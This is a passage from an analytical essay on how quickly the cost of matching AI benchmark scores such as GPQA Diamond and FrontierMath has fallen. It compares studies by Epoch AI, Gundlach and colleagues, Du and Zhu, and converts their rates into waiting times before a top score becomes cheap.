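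These slopes depend on very few models. The 21 thresholds use a total of 36 distinct price observations. Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, provides the last and lowest price for nine of the thresholds, and the last point has an especially large effect on the slope of a fitted line.

The 900-fold figure shows how hard. It comes from GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond, and the line runs through four models:

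| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 | 61% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell about 60-fold in seven months. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives a drop of roughly 880-fold, which nobody observed. Phi 4 only just reaches the required score. If it had scored one point lower, the next models to set a lowest price would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same method would give about 150-fold a year (both rates recalculated from Epoch AI's prices). One point is well within the noise, since Epoch AI compared 33 of its own GPQA Diamond results with another organisation's results for the same models and found that they differed by 2.9 points on average. Gundlach and colleagues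 had the same problem when they tried GPQA Diamond, because their top score band contained two data points.

Removing Phi 4 changes the lag less than it changes the slope. Without Phi 4, the price of GPT-4o's score would have fallen below $1 about two weeks later, and the lag at $0.20 would have grown from seven months to nearly nine.

### What reasoning models did to the measure

Price per token is a good proxy for the cost of answering a question only if the models compared write answers of similar length. Epoch AI checked this for six of its trends, using token counts from its own benchmark runs, and found that the cost of running the tests had mostly fallen about as fast as the token price. Where the two differed most, the cost fell 200-fold a year and the token price 400-fold. But the study left out reasoning models.

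Price per token could already look strange as a measure by the end of 2024. Appenzeller noted that OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists o1's score on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad as 74.4%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, and describes o1 as nearly six times more expensive. The models' list prices for output, $60 and $10 per million tokens, differ by a factor of six, so the comparison seems to leave out the extra tokens o1 writes. If o1 wrote five times as many tokens, each answer would cost thirty times as much.

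A reasoning model can also have the lower token price and the higher bill. The list prices that *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* collected on 24 September 2026 put OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at $8 per million output tokens and GPT-4o at $10. Suppose GPT-4o writes 1,943 tokens to answer a question and o3 writes 8,728, which are the averages the paper measured for the small Qwen model with reasoning off and on. The counts are borrowed, but the prices are real:

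| | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $10 | 1,943 | $0.019 |
| o3 | $8 | 8,728 | $0.070 |

o3's tokens are a fifth cheaper and its answer costs about 3.6 times as much. It would be the more expensive model whenever it wrote more than 1.25 times as many tokens. Now apply a ceiling. A limit of $9 per million tokens admits o3 and shuts out GPT-4o, while a limit of five cents a question does exactly the opposite.

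Such reversals have other causes besides longer answers. Chen and colleagues, whose comparisons Moon reports, attribute reversals on single questions to the number of reasoning tokens. When a model works through a task in many steps, they also attribute them to the number of turns and the amount of earlier text the model must reread.

Reasoning models undermine this measure whether a study includes or excludes them. If it includes them, their token prices make expensive scores look cheap. If it excludes them, as Epoch AI did, it omits the record scores from late 2024 onward, such as o1's 74.4%, and so has no starting point for counting the months.

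Epoch AI now takes a similar view of its own study. In December 2025, its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* still presented the study as a sign that any existing capability would soon be very cheap if the trend held. Two months later, Denain wrote in a note to his essay for Epoch AI that the study "isn't ideal evidence". He pointed out that it omits reasoning models and that longer output is worth paying for on some tasks. He also judged it "unusually vulnerable" to benchmark contamination, meaning that models may have trained on the test questions or similar material.

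Contamination shortens lags because a small, cheap model that has seen the questions reaches the threshold before it has the ability that the threshold is supposed to represent. The 2025 study warned that developers seemed to have been tailoring their training to benchmarks more often since 2024, the period when prices in its data fell fastest. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from training aimed at the benchmarks, but there is no way to tell from the study how much.

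### Token prices after 2024

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), the most recent academic study of token prices, addresses a different question from the earlier three. It sorts 62 price records into tiers by input price and fits a steady decline to each. Economy models, under $0.50 per million input tokens, halved in price every 1.10 years, and models between $0.50 and $5 every 1.55 years. For flagship models, above $5, the fit gives a halving time of 3.59 years but explains only about 3% of the variation, so there is hardly any trend.

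These rates are much slower than tenfold a year. A halving every 1.10 years is a decline of about 1.9-fold annually. The rates are compatible with the earlier studies, which track the price of a fixed score, while Du tracks the price of a tier. When a new economy model matches an old flagship, the price of that score falls sharply even if flagship prices stay the same. Du's tiers also miss some price declines, since a model whose price falls below $5 leaves the flagship group. Du does give one estimate at constant quality, a 99.3% fall in cost between early 2023 and late 2025, or about sixfold a year. That estimate deserves caution, because the paper's separate index of quality per dollar of token price rose only about ninefold over the same period.

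Du adds that these savings do not carry over to the newest top models. Token prices have fallen little for buyers who always want the best model. GPT-5.5 listed at $30 per million output tokens in September 2026, three times the price of GPT-4o. A new record score can therefore be expensive at first, even if the price of matching the previous record has fallen.

Du places the market's turning point in May 2024, when GPT-4o offered GPT-4-level performance for $5 per million input tokens instead of $30 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered at $0.14. A statistical test for a break in the price series gives p = 0.005 for that month. That p-value is too low because Du chose the month by searching for the strongest result, but the date is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that price declines sped up after January 2024.

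In Du's data, reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models, based on quarterly ratios of 83, 19, 0.5 and 23. The 0.5 is from early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% less than o1. Du concludes that the premium reflected market power, because no firm could profitably sell reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit at $0.55. The premium also measures only the price per token, not the number of tokens a model writes.

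Du's index of quality per dollar rose about fourfold during 2024 and then only 3.5% by the end of 2025. But token prices don't reflect savings from using fewer tokens. The FrontierMath score in Epoch AI's example became cheaper during 2025 because a newer model needed fewer tokens to reach it. Epoch AI's 2026 study measures cost per question instead of price per token.

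## Epoch AI's 2026 measurement of cost per question on five benchmarks

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Luke Emberson, his co-author at Epoch AI, measured cost per question, so their study can include reasoning models. Their rate is far below the 50-fold median in Epoch AI's token-price study and somewhat above the five- to tenfold range that Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

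*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results as rates of decline rather than waiting times, so all the lags below are calculated from those rates and prices.

### The benchmarks and the correction for guessing

Two of the five benchmarks test mathematics. OTIS Mock AIME has problems in the style of the AIME contest, and Epoch AI used only the first three tiers of FrontierMath, leaving out the fourth and hardest. GPQA Diamond covers science. The other two are Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. Epoch AI does not name the game in Mystery Game Puzzles, which would make it hard for developers to deliberately train a model on it.

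On a multiple-choice test some of the score comes free. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, and a program that picks at random gets about 25% right at no cost. Epoch AI therefore measures GPQA scores from the guessing level upwards:

corrected score = (raw score − 25%) / (100% − 25%).

A model that answers 81.25% of the questions correctly has a corrected score of 75%. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, like much of the press coverage, gives the 75% as the share of right answers. A model that got 75% of the answers right would have a corrected score of only 67%. An earlier and cheaper model may have reached that score, which would give a different lag. The GPQA score assigned to GPT-4 in the older token-price data is 33% raw but about 11% corrected, so it means little. For OTIS Mock AIME, where a guess has about one chance in a thousand of being right, the raw and corrected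 scores are practically the same.

### Rates by benchmark, and where costs stood still

Costs fell more slowly on the games than on mathematics. The table shows how long the cost of a record score would take to fall to the ceiling from 10 and 100 times that level, assuming Roodman and Bye's quarterly rates stay constant.

| Benchmarks | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Lag from 10 times the ceiling | Lag from 100 times the ceiling |
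|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, slower | 39% | 7-fold | 14 months | 28 months |
| Games, faster | 43% | 10-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| All five | 47% | 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| Mathematics, slower | 50% | 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| Mathematics, faster | 52% | 19-fold | 9 months | 19 months |

If the headline figure is a simple average of the five benchmarks, the cost per question on GPQA Diamond must have fallen about 50% a quarter, close to the rate for the mathematics tests.

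Costs may have fallen faster in mathematics than in games partly because models were trained to do well on the tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI randomised parts of some benchmarks to make this harder, and that costs fell faster on the benchmarks without randomised parts. If the slower rates are closer to the truth, a record at ten times the ceiling takes about 14 months to become cheap, not 11. But developers have also put a great deal of effort into mathematical reasoning and presumably much less into chess, so costs might fall more slowly on chess puzzles even if nobody had trained on any test.

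Even the slowest of these rates is fast compared with other technologies. Pplware reports that Epoch AI compared them with annual price declines of 1.84-fold for DNA sequencing from 2001 to 2025, 1.51-fold for computing from 1940 to 2001, 1.16-fold for lithium-ion batteries from 1991 to 2024 and 1.05-fold for household electricity in the United States from 1892 to 1973. At those rates, a product launched at ten times the most a buyer will pay would fall to that price in about 4 years for sequencing, 6 for computing, 16 for batteries and 47 for electricity. Roodman and Emberson concede that the comparison is uneven, because the other series follow market prices of fairly uniform products while theirs combines varied services that keep changing.

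The averages don't show how differently costs fell on each benchmark. According to Tom's Hardware, costs fell fairly steadily on OTIS Mock AIME and the chess puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, they fell rapidly in some periods and plateaued in between. On FrontierMath, they barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped steeply in mid-2026.

The FrontierMath history is consistent with Epoch AI's comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2, in which the cost fell about fivefold a year, much slower than either mathematics rate in the table. An analyst who measured FrontierMath lags in spring 2026 would have found many scores not yet matched at low cost and might have concluded that research mathematics was staying expensive. A few months later, those same scores had been matched.

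A sudden drop also makes the choice of ceiling matter less. Suppose a score costs $1.60 a question for twelve months and then falls overnight to $0.10. The lag is twelve months whether the ceiling is $1.00, $0.50 or $0.10, but the annual decline factor is 1 the day before the drop and 16 the day after. For a benchmark with this kind of history, the date of the drop is more useful than the fitted rate.

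### Does the slowdown follow the age of a score or the calendar?

Roodman and Bye report that cost per question initially falls 66% a quarter and, two years on, 32% a quarter, which they describe as half as fast. The time needed for the same proportional drop nearly triples. At 66% a quarter, the cost halves every 1.9 months and falls tenfold in 6.4 months. At 32%, it takes 5.4 months to halve and 17.9 months to fall tenfold.

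Roodman and Bye use "two years later" to mean two years after a model first reached a given score. They write that the decline slows "for each given level of performance", and the launch premium they suggest as an explanation would also wear off as a score ages. Hindustan Times and Pplware read the result the same way. Tom's Hardware instead takes the phrase to mean two years further on in the history of AI, and suggests that AI progress may be slowing or that more expensive energy and hardware have made costs harder to cut, particularly in 2026.

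If the slowdown depends on a score's age, the cost of matching a record set in 2026 falls as fast in the early months as it did for one set in 2024, and the lag to a given fraction of the launch cost does not change. If the slowdown depends on the calendar date, the cost of matching each new record starts falling at a slower rate than the one before, and the lag grows. The table shows the lags in months. Those for the calendar reading are based on the assumption that the rate of decline fell steadily (in logarithms) from 66% a quarter in January 2024 to 32% in January 2026 and then stayed there.

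| Record set in | 10 times the ceiling, slowing by age | 10 times, slowing by calendar | 100 times, slowing by age | 100 times, slowing by calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| January 2025 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 30.4 |
| January 2026 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 35.8 |

Three years of data are too few to show clearly whether a slow decline in the cost of older scores reflects their age, the recent date or something particular to easier scores. A score that was two years old by September 2026 must date from before autumn 2024, so every observation of an old score comes from 2025 or 2026 and concerns a level that models reached early. Statisticians have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, generation and survey year.

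The individual histories, however, favour a score's age over the calendar date as the explanation for the slowdown. If the calendar date were the cause, then under the table's assumptions the cost of a score first reached in January 2025 would have fallen only about 20-fold in the next 18 months. The cost in Roodman and Bye's GPQA example fell 725-fold in about that time. FrontierMath costs also fell most sharply in mid-2026, when a calendar slowdown should have been strongest. These are only two cases, one of them chosen as an illustration, so an industry-wide slowdown could still exist. The slowdown also appeared in only three of the five benchmarks, so there may be nothing to explain in the other two.

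A launch premium probably cannot account for the whole pattern. Over two years, a decline that slows steadily from 66% to 32% a quarter cuts costs about 350-fold, while a constant 32% cuts them about 22-fold. If technical progress accounted for only the constant 32% and the premium wearing off accounted for the rest, the first seller would have to charge about 16 times the competitive price. Some of the early fall must therefore have other sources, including the shape of the cost-score frontier. The last few points a model can reach are by far its most expensive because they require very long reasoning, and a slightly better model reaches them without that extra reasoning.

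The cost of matching old scores may also be approaching a floor. Even a model that answers without reasoning has to read the question, which costs $0.00005 for a 250-token question at GPT-5.6 Luna's current input price. Once a model needs only a few hundred tokens to answer, there are few tokens left to cut, so further declines in cost have to come almost entirely from lower prices per token.

### From 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent

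Roodman and Bye's main example is a corrected score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. They estimate that OpenAI's o3, whose release they date to 31 January 2025, reached it for an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, they write, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. (The rounded costs give 750-fold.) A thirteenfold drop each year would have cut the cost about 47-fold over the same period.

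The date appears to be wrong, because OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The model it released on 31 January was o3-mini, which is smaller. Clubic also places the o3 result in spring 2025. The cost and the score both fit o3 better than o3-mini. At launch, OpenAI charged $40 per million output tokens for o3 and $4.40 for o3-mini, so 30 cents buys about 7,500 tokens from o3, a normal length for a reasoning model on a hard question, and about 68,000 from o3-mini. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 got 83.3% of GPQA Diamond right and o3-mini got 77.0%, which is below the required 81.25%. Epoch AI's list of scores is consistent with either date, since it has o1-mini at 60% in September 2024 and xAI's Grok 4 at 87% in July 2025.

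With o3's actual release date, the lag shrinks by less than three months, from 18 months to about 15, but the annualised decline rises from about 80-fold to about 190-fold. As with the 900-fold figure in the token-price study, small errors in the data affect the rate much more than the lag.

At Luna's prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and again assuming a 250-token question, $0.0004 covers about 290 tokens of reasoning and answer. That is roughly one twenty-fifth of o3's 7,500 tokens, and each token cost about one thirty-third as much.

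OpenAI's price cut in July 2026 probably accounts for a factor of five in the 725-fold fall from o3 to Luna. Luna's input price fell from $1 to $0.20, and if the output price fell in the same proportion, it was $6 before. At those earlier prices, $0.0004 would cover the question and only about 25 tokens of output, hardly enough for any reasoning. The published figure therefore most likely uses the prices after the cut, even though Roodman and Bye attach it to Luna's release. Without the cut, the same answers would have cost about $0.002 each, a 145-fold drop from o3. On a logarithmic scale, the cut accounts for about a quarter of the total fall.

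Even after this adjustment, the cost in the example fell faster than the study's averages. If the decline slowed with age at the reported rates, the cost would fall about 75-fold in the 15 months from April 2025, or about 136-fold in the 18 months from the January date.

### Price cuts as the end of a lag

A price cut alone can end a lag. With a ceiling of $0.001 per question, Luna would have been too expensive at launch, when it cost about $0.002, but cheap enough the day the price cut took effect.

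OpenAI had also cut the price of o3 from $40 to $8 per million output tokens in June 2025, less than two months after releasing it. If o3 still needed the same number of tokens, the cost of a corrected 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents to about 6 cents a question. With a ten-cent ceiling, the lag for that score was therefore at most two months, and possibly shorter if another model fell below the ceiling sooner.

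A fivefold drop is large compared with the usual pace. Costs take about seven and a half months to fall that far at 13-fold a year, and a little over a year at the 4.7-fold a year typical of a two-year-old score. The timing of one commercial decision can therefore change a lag by more than the difference between any two of the benchmark rates in Epoch AI's study. Such decisions also tend to come in bunches, like the round of price cuts and freezes that PYMNTS reported in August 2026. Freezes don't end any lags, but several cuts in the same month can end dozens across many benchmarks. An analyst who averages lags by the month they ended would then see a burst of progress that was partly due to a price war.

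Calculating a lag requires the date of each price as well as the model's release date. If a dataset paired o3's present price of $8 with its release date, the GPQA score would appear to have cost 6 cents per question at launch, and a two-month lag at the ten-cent ceiling would disappear. Temporary discounts are a separate problem, because a one-week promotion can end a lag by definition even though it would not cover a buyer planning a year's work. Counting only prices that last, say, three months would be a sensible refinement.

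### Lags for one score, early and late

The known prices set limits on the lag for the o3-level score. The study's average rates show how the cost of a typical score would have fallen from the same 30 cents. The figures are in months, counted from April 2025.

| Ceiling per question | Typical score, constant 13-fold decline | Typical score, decline slowing with age | The o3-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
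| $0.10 | 5 | 3 | at most 2 |
| $0.01 | 16 | 11 | at most 15 |
| $0.001 | 27 | 23 | at most 15 |

The last column gives upper limits because some model between o3 and Luna may have reached the score below a cent. GPQA's plateaus make it unwise to interpolate. Even so, the limit at the lowest ceiling shows that the score became cheap at least eight months sooner than the average rates imply.

The price per million tokens of matching GPT-4's 33% on GPQA fell at least 187-fold in 14 months, from $37.50 to $0.20 or less. The cost of an o3-level score fell by more than that within 15 months. If a score counts as cheap at 1/187 of its launch cost, the early lag was 14 months and the later one was at most 15, and possibly much shorter. These two cases therefore give no sign that GPQA scores now take longer to become cheap relative to their launch cost.

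The comparison is rough because the early figure uses token prices and the late one uses cost per question. However, GPT-4 and the models that replaced it were not reasoning models and probably wrote answers of similar length.

Using a fixed dollar ceiling gives much the same answer. If GPT-4 wrote 500 tokens for each 250-token question, its launch prices of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens put the cost at about 4 cents per question, roughly an eighth of o3's cost at launch. The cost of GPT-4's score had to fall about fourfold to get under one cent, which took 11 to 12 months. The cost of the o3-level score had to fall 30-fold, which took at most 15 months. The faster decline made up for most or all of the considerable extra time that o3's higher launch cost should have added.

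### List prices, loyal buyers and short questions

Epoch AI's figures measure what buyers pay, not whether sellers cover their costs. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's summary, asked how much of the decline comes from investors subsidising AI companies, and assumed that the curve would be much flatter with the losses added back. Adding them back flattens the curve only if subsidies have grown as a share of costs. Prices that fall 13-fold a year fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies charged their full costs in 2023 and sold at half of cost by 2026, the underlying decline would be about 1,100-fold, or 10-fold a year. For the underlying decline to be only 6-fold a year, they would have to be selling at a tenth of cost by 2026. Subsidies therefore give more reason to doubt that today's prices will last than to doubt that costs have fallen quickly.

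Actual buyers also wait longer than the study's ideal buyer, who always uses the cheapest model that is good enough. Roodman and Emberson acknowledge that people do not switch constantly and so save less. A company that reviews its choice of model once a year, on a date unrelated to releases and price cuts, waits another six months on average after a score becomes cheap. For many scores, that would lengthen the lag by half.

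The claim that the price of thought has fallen 13-fold a year for five years goes beyond the measured data, which begin in 2023. Roodman and Bye base the earlier part on "coarser evidence" going back to GPT-3's public release in November 2021. Falling 13-fold a year for five years gives a total fall of about 370,000-fold. The three measured years account for a factor of 2,200, and the two earlier, extrapolated years for a factor of 169. Appenzeller's rate of tenfold a year from the same starting date would make the second factor 100, so the extrapolation looks reasonable. However, it can't be used to calculate lags for records set in 2022, because a lag requires a dated cost for a particular score.

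A more serious restriction is that all five benchmarks ask self-contained questions that a model can answer in one go, and the cheapest answers can be extremely short. Another reader of the summary, who signs as Mira, pointed out that open-ended work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected its cost to fall much more slowly. Clubic cites a forecast from the consultancy Gartner that running a process built on AI agents, which send many requests to complete one task, could cost over five times as much by 2028 despite more efficient models. Part of that increase would come from agents taking on larger jobs, which does not make any given job more expensive. But an agent has to repeatedly reread its instructions, files and earlier steps, and it can't cut that reading by 25 times by thinking less.

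## Other studies of cost per task, and why their rates differ

Costs may fall more slowly for software repair, which agents do over many steps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes real faults in software projects, fell 4.7-fold a year. But the estimate rests on 13 observations, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual rise of nearly half, so they concede that there may have been no progress.

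The researchers had more data for the two question-and-answer benchmarks. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on OTIS Mock AIME, which they round to a range of five- to tenfold.

### The cheapest model at each score

Gundlach and colleagues took token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and lists their prices, and kept the lowest price that any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied those prices by the token counts that Epoch AI had recorded when it ran the benchmarks. A model whose price changed appears more than once, so 93 models give 138 observations on GPQA Diamond. They then fitted

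log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The coefficient β₂ measures how fast cost falls among models with the same score. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to about 68%.

The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier, and it corresponds to the cost-score frontier followed over time. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted the equation to every model, and to the open-weight models on the frontier:

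| Benchmark | Frontier models | All models | Open-weight frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 1.6 | too few models |

The frontier rate is the right one for measuring how long a top score takes to become cheap. The frontier sample excludes new models that cost more and score no better, which biases the estimate towards a decline in cost, but a buyer looking for the cheapest way to reach a score would ignore those models too.

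Gundlach and colleagues used the open-weight models, which should sell close to cost, to separate the causes of the decline. After removing a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, the open-weight rates are about 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3-fold on AIME. They attribute this remainder to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and distillation. They attribute the difference in rates between open-weight and other models, a factor of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME (calculated from the table), to competition.

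The competition factor is a residual, so it would also include any technical lead that closed developers gained during the period. On GPQA Diamond, it is too small to distinguish from noise. If the factor on AIME does reflect shrinking margins, that effect cannot last long. At the open-weight rate of 4.7-fold a year, a record that launches at ten times the ceiling takes 18 months to become cheap, compared with 11 months at 11.7-fold.

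### Coding tasks and the choice of regression

Costs fell much faster on two coding benchmarks. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback, with five calls per task. In summer 2025, the benchmark's maintainers ran all the major models still available through providers. For each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in five-point steps, they tracked the cheapest model to reach it over time. At many levels, the cost fell more than 100-fold in two years.

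They then set the starting cost at each level to 1, sampled the costs monthly, pooled the levels and fitted a line to the logarithm of cost over time. They did the same for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, using about a year of published results. Each benchmark gave three answers, depending on the regression:

| Regression | WeirdML: cost halves every | Annual decline | Aider Polyglot: cost halves every | Annual decline |
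|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in cost only | 2.37 months | 33-fold | 2.43 months | 31-fold |
| Errors in both | 1.99 months | 65-fold | 1.41 months | 365-fold |
| Errors in time only | 1.67 months | 146-fold | 1.03 months | about 3,200-fold |

The annual rates are calculated from the halving times. The top row uses ordinary regression, which fits the line closest to the observed costs at each date. The bottom row fits the line closest to the observed dates at each cost. The middle row allows for errors in both cost and date, in a proportion that the analyst has to pick.

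These lines lie further apart when the points are more scattered. The slope of the top-row line divided by that of the bottom-row line always equals R², the share of the variation in log cost that the trend over time accounts for. R² is about 0.70 for WeirdML and 0.42 for Aider Polyglot (calculated from the halving times). A straight-line trend therefore accounts for less than half of the variation in log cost on Aider Polyglot, and any single annual rate quoted for it depends mostly on the choice of method.

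The reversed regression estimates a date from a cost, as a lag requires, but it makes the wait look too short. Levels that have not yet reached a low cost are missing from the data at that cost, and their dates would be late. An average of completed lags has the same bias. The top row is safer for estimating a lag, and it implies about eight months for a tenfold fall in cost on either benchmark.

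The WeirdML data also make price cuts hard to date, because the maintainers applied prices from summer 2025 to each model's whole history. This matters little for closed models, whose prices seldom change, but competing hosts often cut the price of open-weight ones. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task in June 2023, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for about $0.0014, or 430 times less. If that price was available when Llama 3.3 70B came out in December 2024, the cost fell about 57-fold a year. If hosts didn't offer it until June 2025, the cost fell about 21-fold a year.

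Launch order can also distort a rate. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini on the same day. If o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the cost of reaching the 35% level would have started much higher and then fallen steeply in one day.

### Comparisons between two models

Some estimates compare only two models. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, the cost of scoring roughly 27% fell about threefold in the eight months between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, a rate of 5.2-fold a year. The threefold figure is approximate. A fall of 2.5-fold or 3.5-fold would mean a rate of 4.0-fold or 6.5-fold a year, and at those rates a tenfold fall would take between 15 and 20 months.

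The comparison could understate or overstate the fall in cost. GPT-5.2 may not have been the cheapest model able to score 27% in December 2025, in which case the true fall was larger. But o4-mini ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at low. If o4-mini could have scored 27% with less reasoning, part of the threefold saving was already available in April.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, gives a much shorter wait. It reports that the budget models of August 2026 match the flagship models of one quarter earlier on most benchmarks of agentic and professional work. This three-month lag comes from comparing product tiers, and the comparison may leave out the extra tokens that a budget model needs.

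The review also reports a roughly 60-fold fall in input-token prices from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. That matches GPT-3's $60 per million tokens divided by Luna's price of $1 before the July cut. At Luna's current price of $0.20, the fall is 300-fold, or about 2.6-fold a year. This rate is low because the comparison doesn't adjust for Luna being far more capable than GPT-3.

### The typical price instead of the lowest

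Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford, who wrote *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusts for capability with a method that economists developed for computers, where quality changes too quickly for anyone to follow the price of one machine from year to year. Zhu combined results from 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate per model and fitted

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

to the posted prices of the models on sale. The month term δ shows how the price of a model of unchanged capability moves over time. Because the premium for extra capability shrank during the period, Zhu refitted the equation in overlapping 13-month windows and chained the monthly changes together.

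From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 1.7-fold a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval from 1.1- to 2.4-fold. The posted prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year over the same months.

The result is sensitive to small decisions. Including August 2026 raises the annual decline from 1.7-fold to 2.1-fold. For that month alone, Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and 286 of July's 295 listings dropped out, while 233 of August's 242 were new. Among the 203 models that Zhu could match across the two months, the median price change was zero, so the extra decline probably comes more from the change of source than from the market. With 25-month windows, the index shows a slight price rise.

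The paper's result for cost per task was less stable. In the first version, which used seven-month windows, the price per token fell 0.51 a year in natural log units, while the cost per task rose 0.47, or about 1.6-fold. The interval for the cost per task ran from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 1.39, so Zhu did not claim that it had risen, only that the two trends differed by 0.98, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.95.

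With 13-month windows, the result reversed, and cost per task fell faster than price per token. Those windows left only five monthly changes, though Zhu's own rule required at least twelve. A revised version of the paper withdraws the per-task finding because the intervals at both window lengths include zero. It keeps the findings that price per token fell and that most of this decline does not appear in the posted prices of individual models.

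### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate to an annual decline factor and to the lag for a record that launches at ten times the ceiling. All the lags are calculated from the published figures, as are the annual rates for WeirdML, Aider Polyglot, FrontierMath and *The Price of Intelligence*. Gundlach and colleagues cite the two *Cost-of-Pass* rates, which measure cost per correct answer.

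| Estimate | Period | Annual decline | Lag for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond, frontier models | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5.3 | 17 months |
| The same, OTIS Mock AIME | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 11.7 | 11 months |
| The same, SWE-bench Verified | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 4.7 | 18 months |
| *Cost-of-Pass*, MATH 500 | published 2025 | 24.5 | 9 months |
| *Cost-of-Pass*, AIME 2024 | published 2025 | 3.2 | 24 months |
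| WeirdML, three regressions | mid-2023 – Aug 2025 | 33 to 146 | 8 to 6 months |
| Aider Polyglot, three regressions | about one year | 31 to 3,200 | 8 to 3 months |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath, two models | Apr – Dec 2025 | 5.2 | 17 months |
| *The Price of Intelligence*, per token | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.7 | 54 months |
| The same, per task | 2025 – 2026 | sign uncertain | none |

Epoch AI's later average of a 13-fold decline a year gives a lag of 11 months, near the middle of the table. The rates range from 1.7-fold to 3,200-fold a year, but most of the lags are between 6 and 18 months. The lag depends on the logarithm of the rate, so it varies much less between fast rates than between slow ones. Going from a 100-fold to a 200-fold annual decline shortens the lag by less than a month, while going from fivefold to tenfold shortens it by five months.

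The 54 months should not count as a lag. Old models stay on price lists long after better and cheaper ones appear, and 72% of the models that Zhu matched between July and August 2026 had kept the same price. These listings slow the fall of the index, although nobody has to buy those models. Gundlach and colleagues' results show the same effect within a single dataset, since on each benchmark the rate for all models is lower than the rate for frontier models. On GPQA Diamond, the rates are 3.8-fold for all models and 5.3-fold for frontier models, which makes a difference of about four months in the lag. Zhu adds that an index weighted by usage would probably fall faster, because price-sensitive buyers account for much of the traffic.

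The score level matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted separate trends to bands of GPQA Diamond scores, cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. At those rates, a tenfold drop takes 8 months and 52 months respectively. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more. Another explanation is that models had reached the low scores well before the data begin in April 2024, so the data cover only the later, slower part of the decline in cost. The lowest band is also close to the 25% expected from guessing, and answers at that level were already so cheap that their cost had little room to fall.

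Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline on GPQA Diamond than Epoch AI did, partly because their data cover a different period. The data end in November 2025, about eight months before Luna and its price cut. They start in April 2024, which the group acknowledges may leave out unusually rapid changes in the technology's early stages. The WeirdML data do include 2023, when GPT-4 set records at its original high price.

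Studies also differ in how they determine what a score cost. Ord describes this problem in METR's tests of AI agents, where a model's performance rises with spending and then levels off. METR sometimes spent just enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more. If METR spent more than it needed to reach the plateau on an early run but not on a later one, the cost of the score will seem to have fallen more than it did.

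All of these studies use list prices, but buyers often pay less. According to Zhu, the gap comes from stored-input discounts, batch processing and negotiated contracts, and it has widened unevenly. Even the list price can be unclear. Zhu found three prices at once for one newly released model: the developer's temporary launch discount, a different figure on a price-tracking site and a third from outside hosts.

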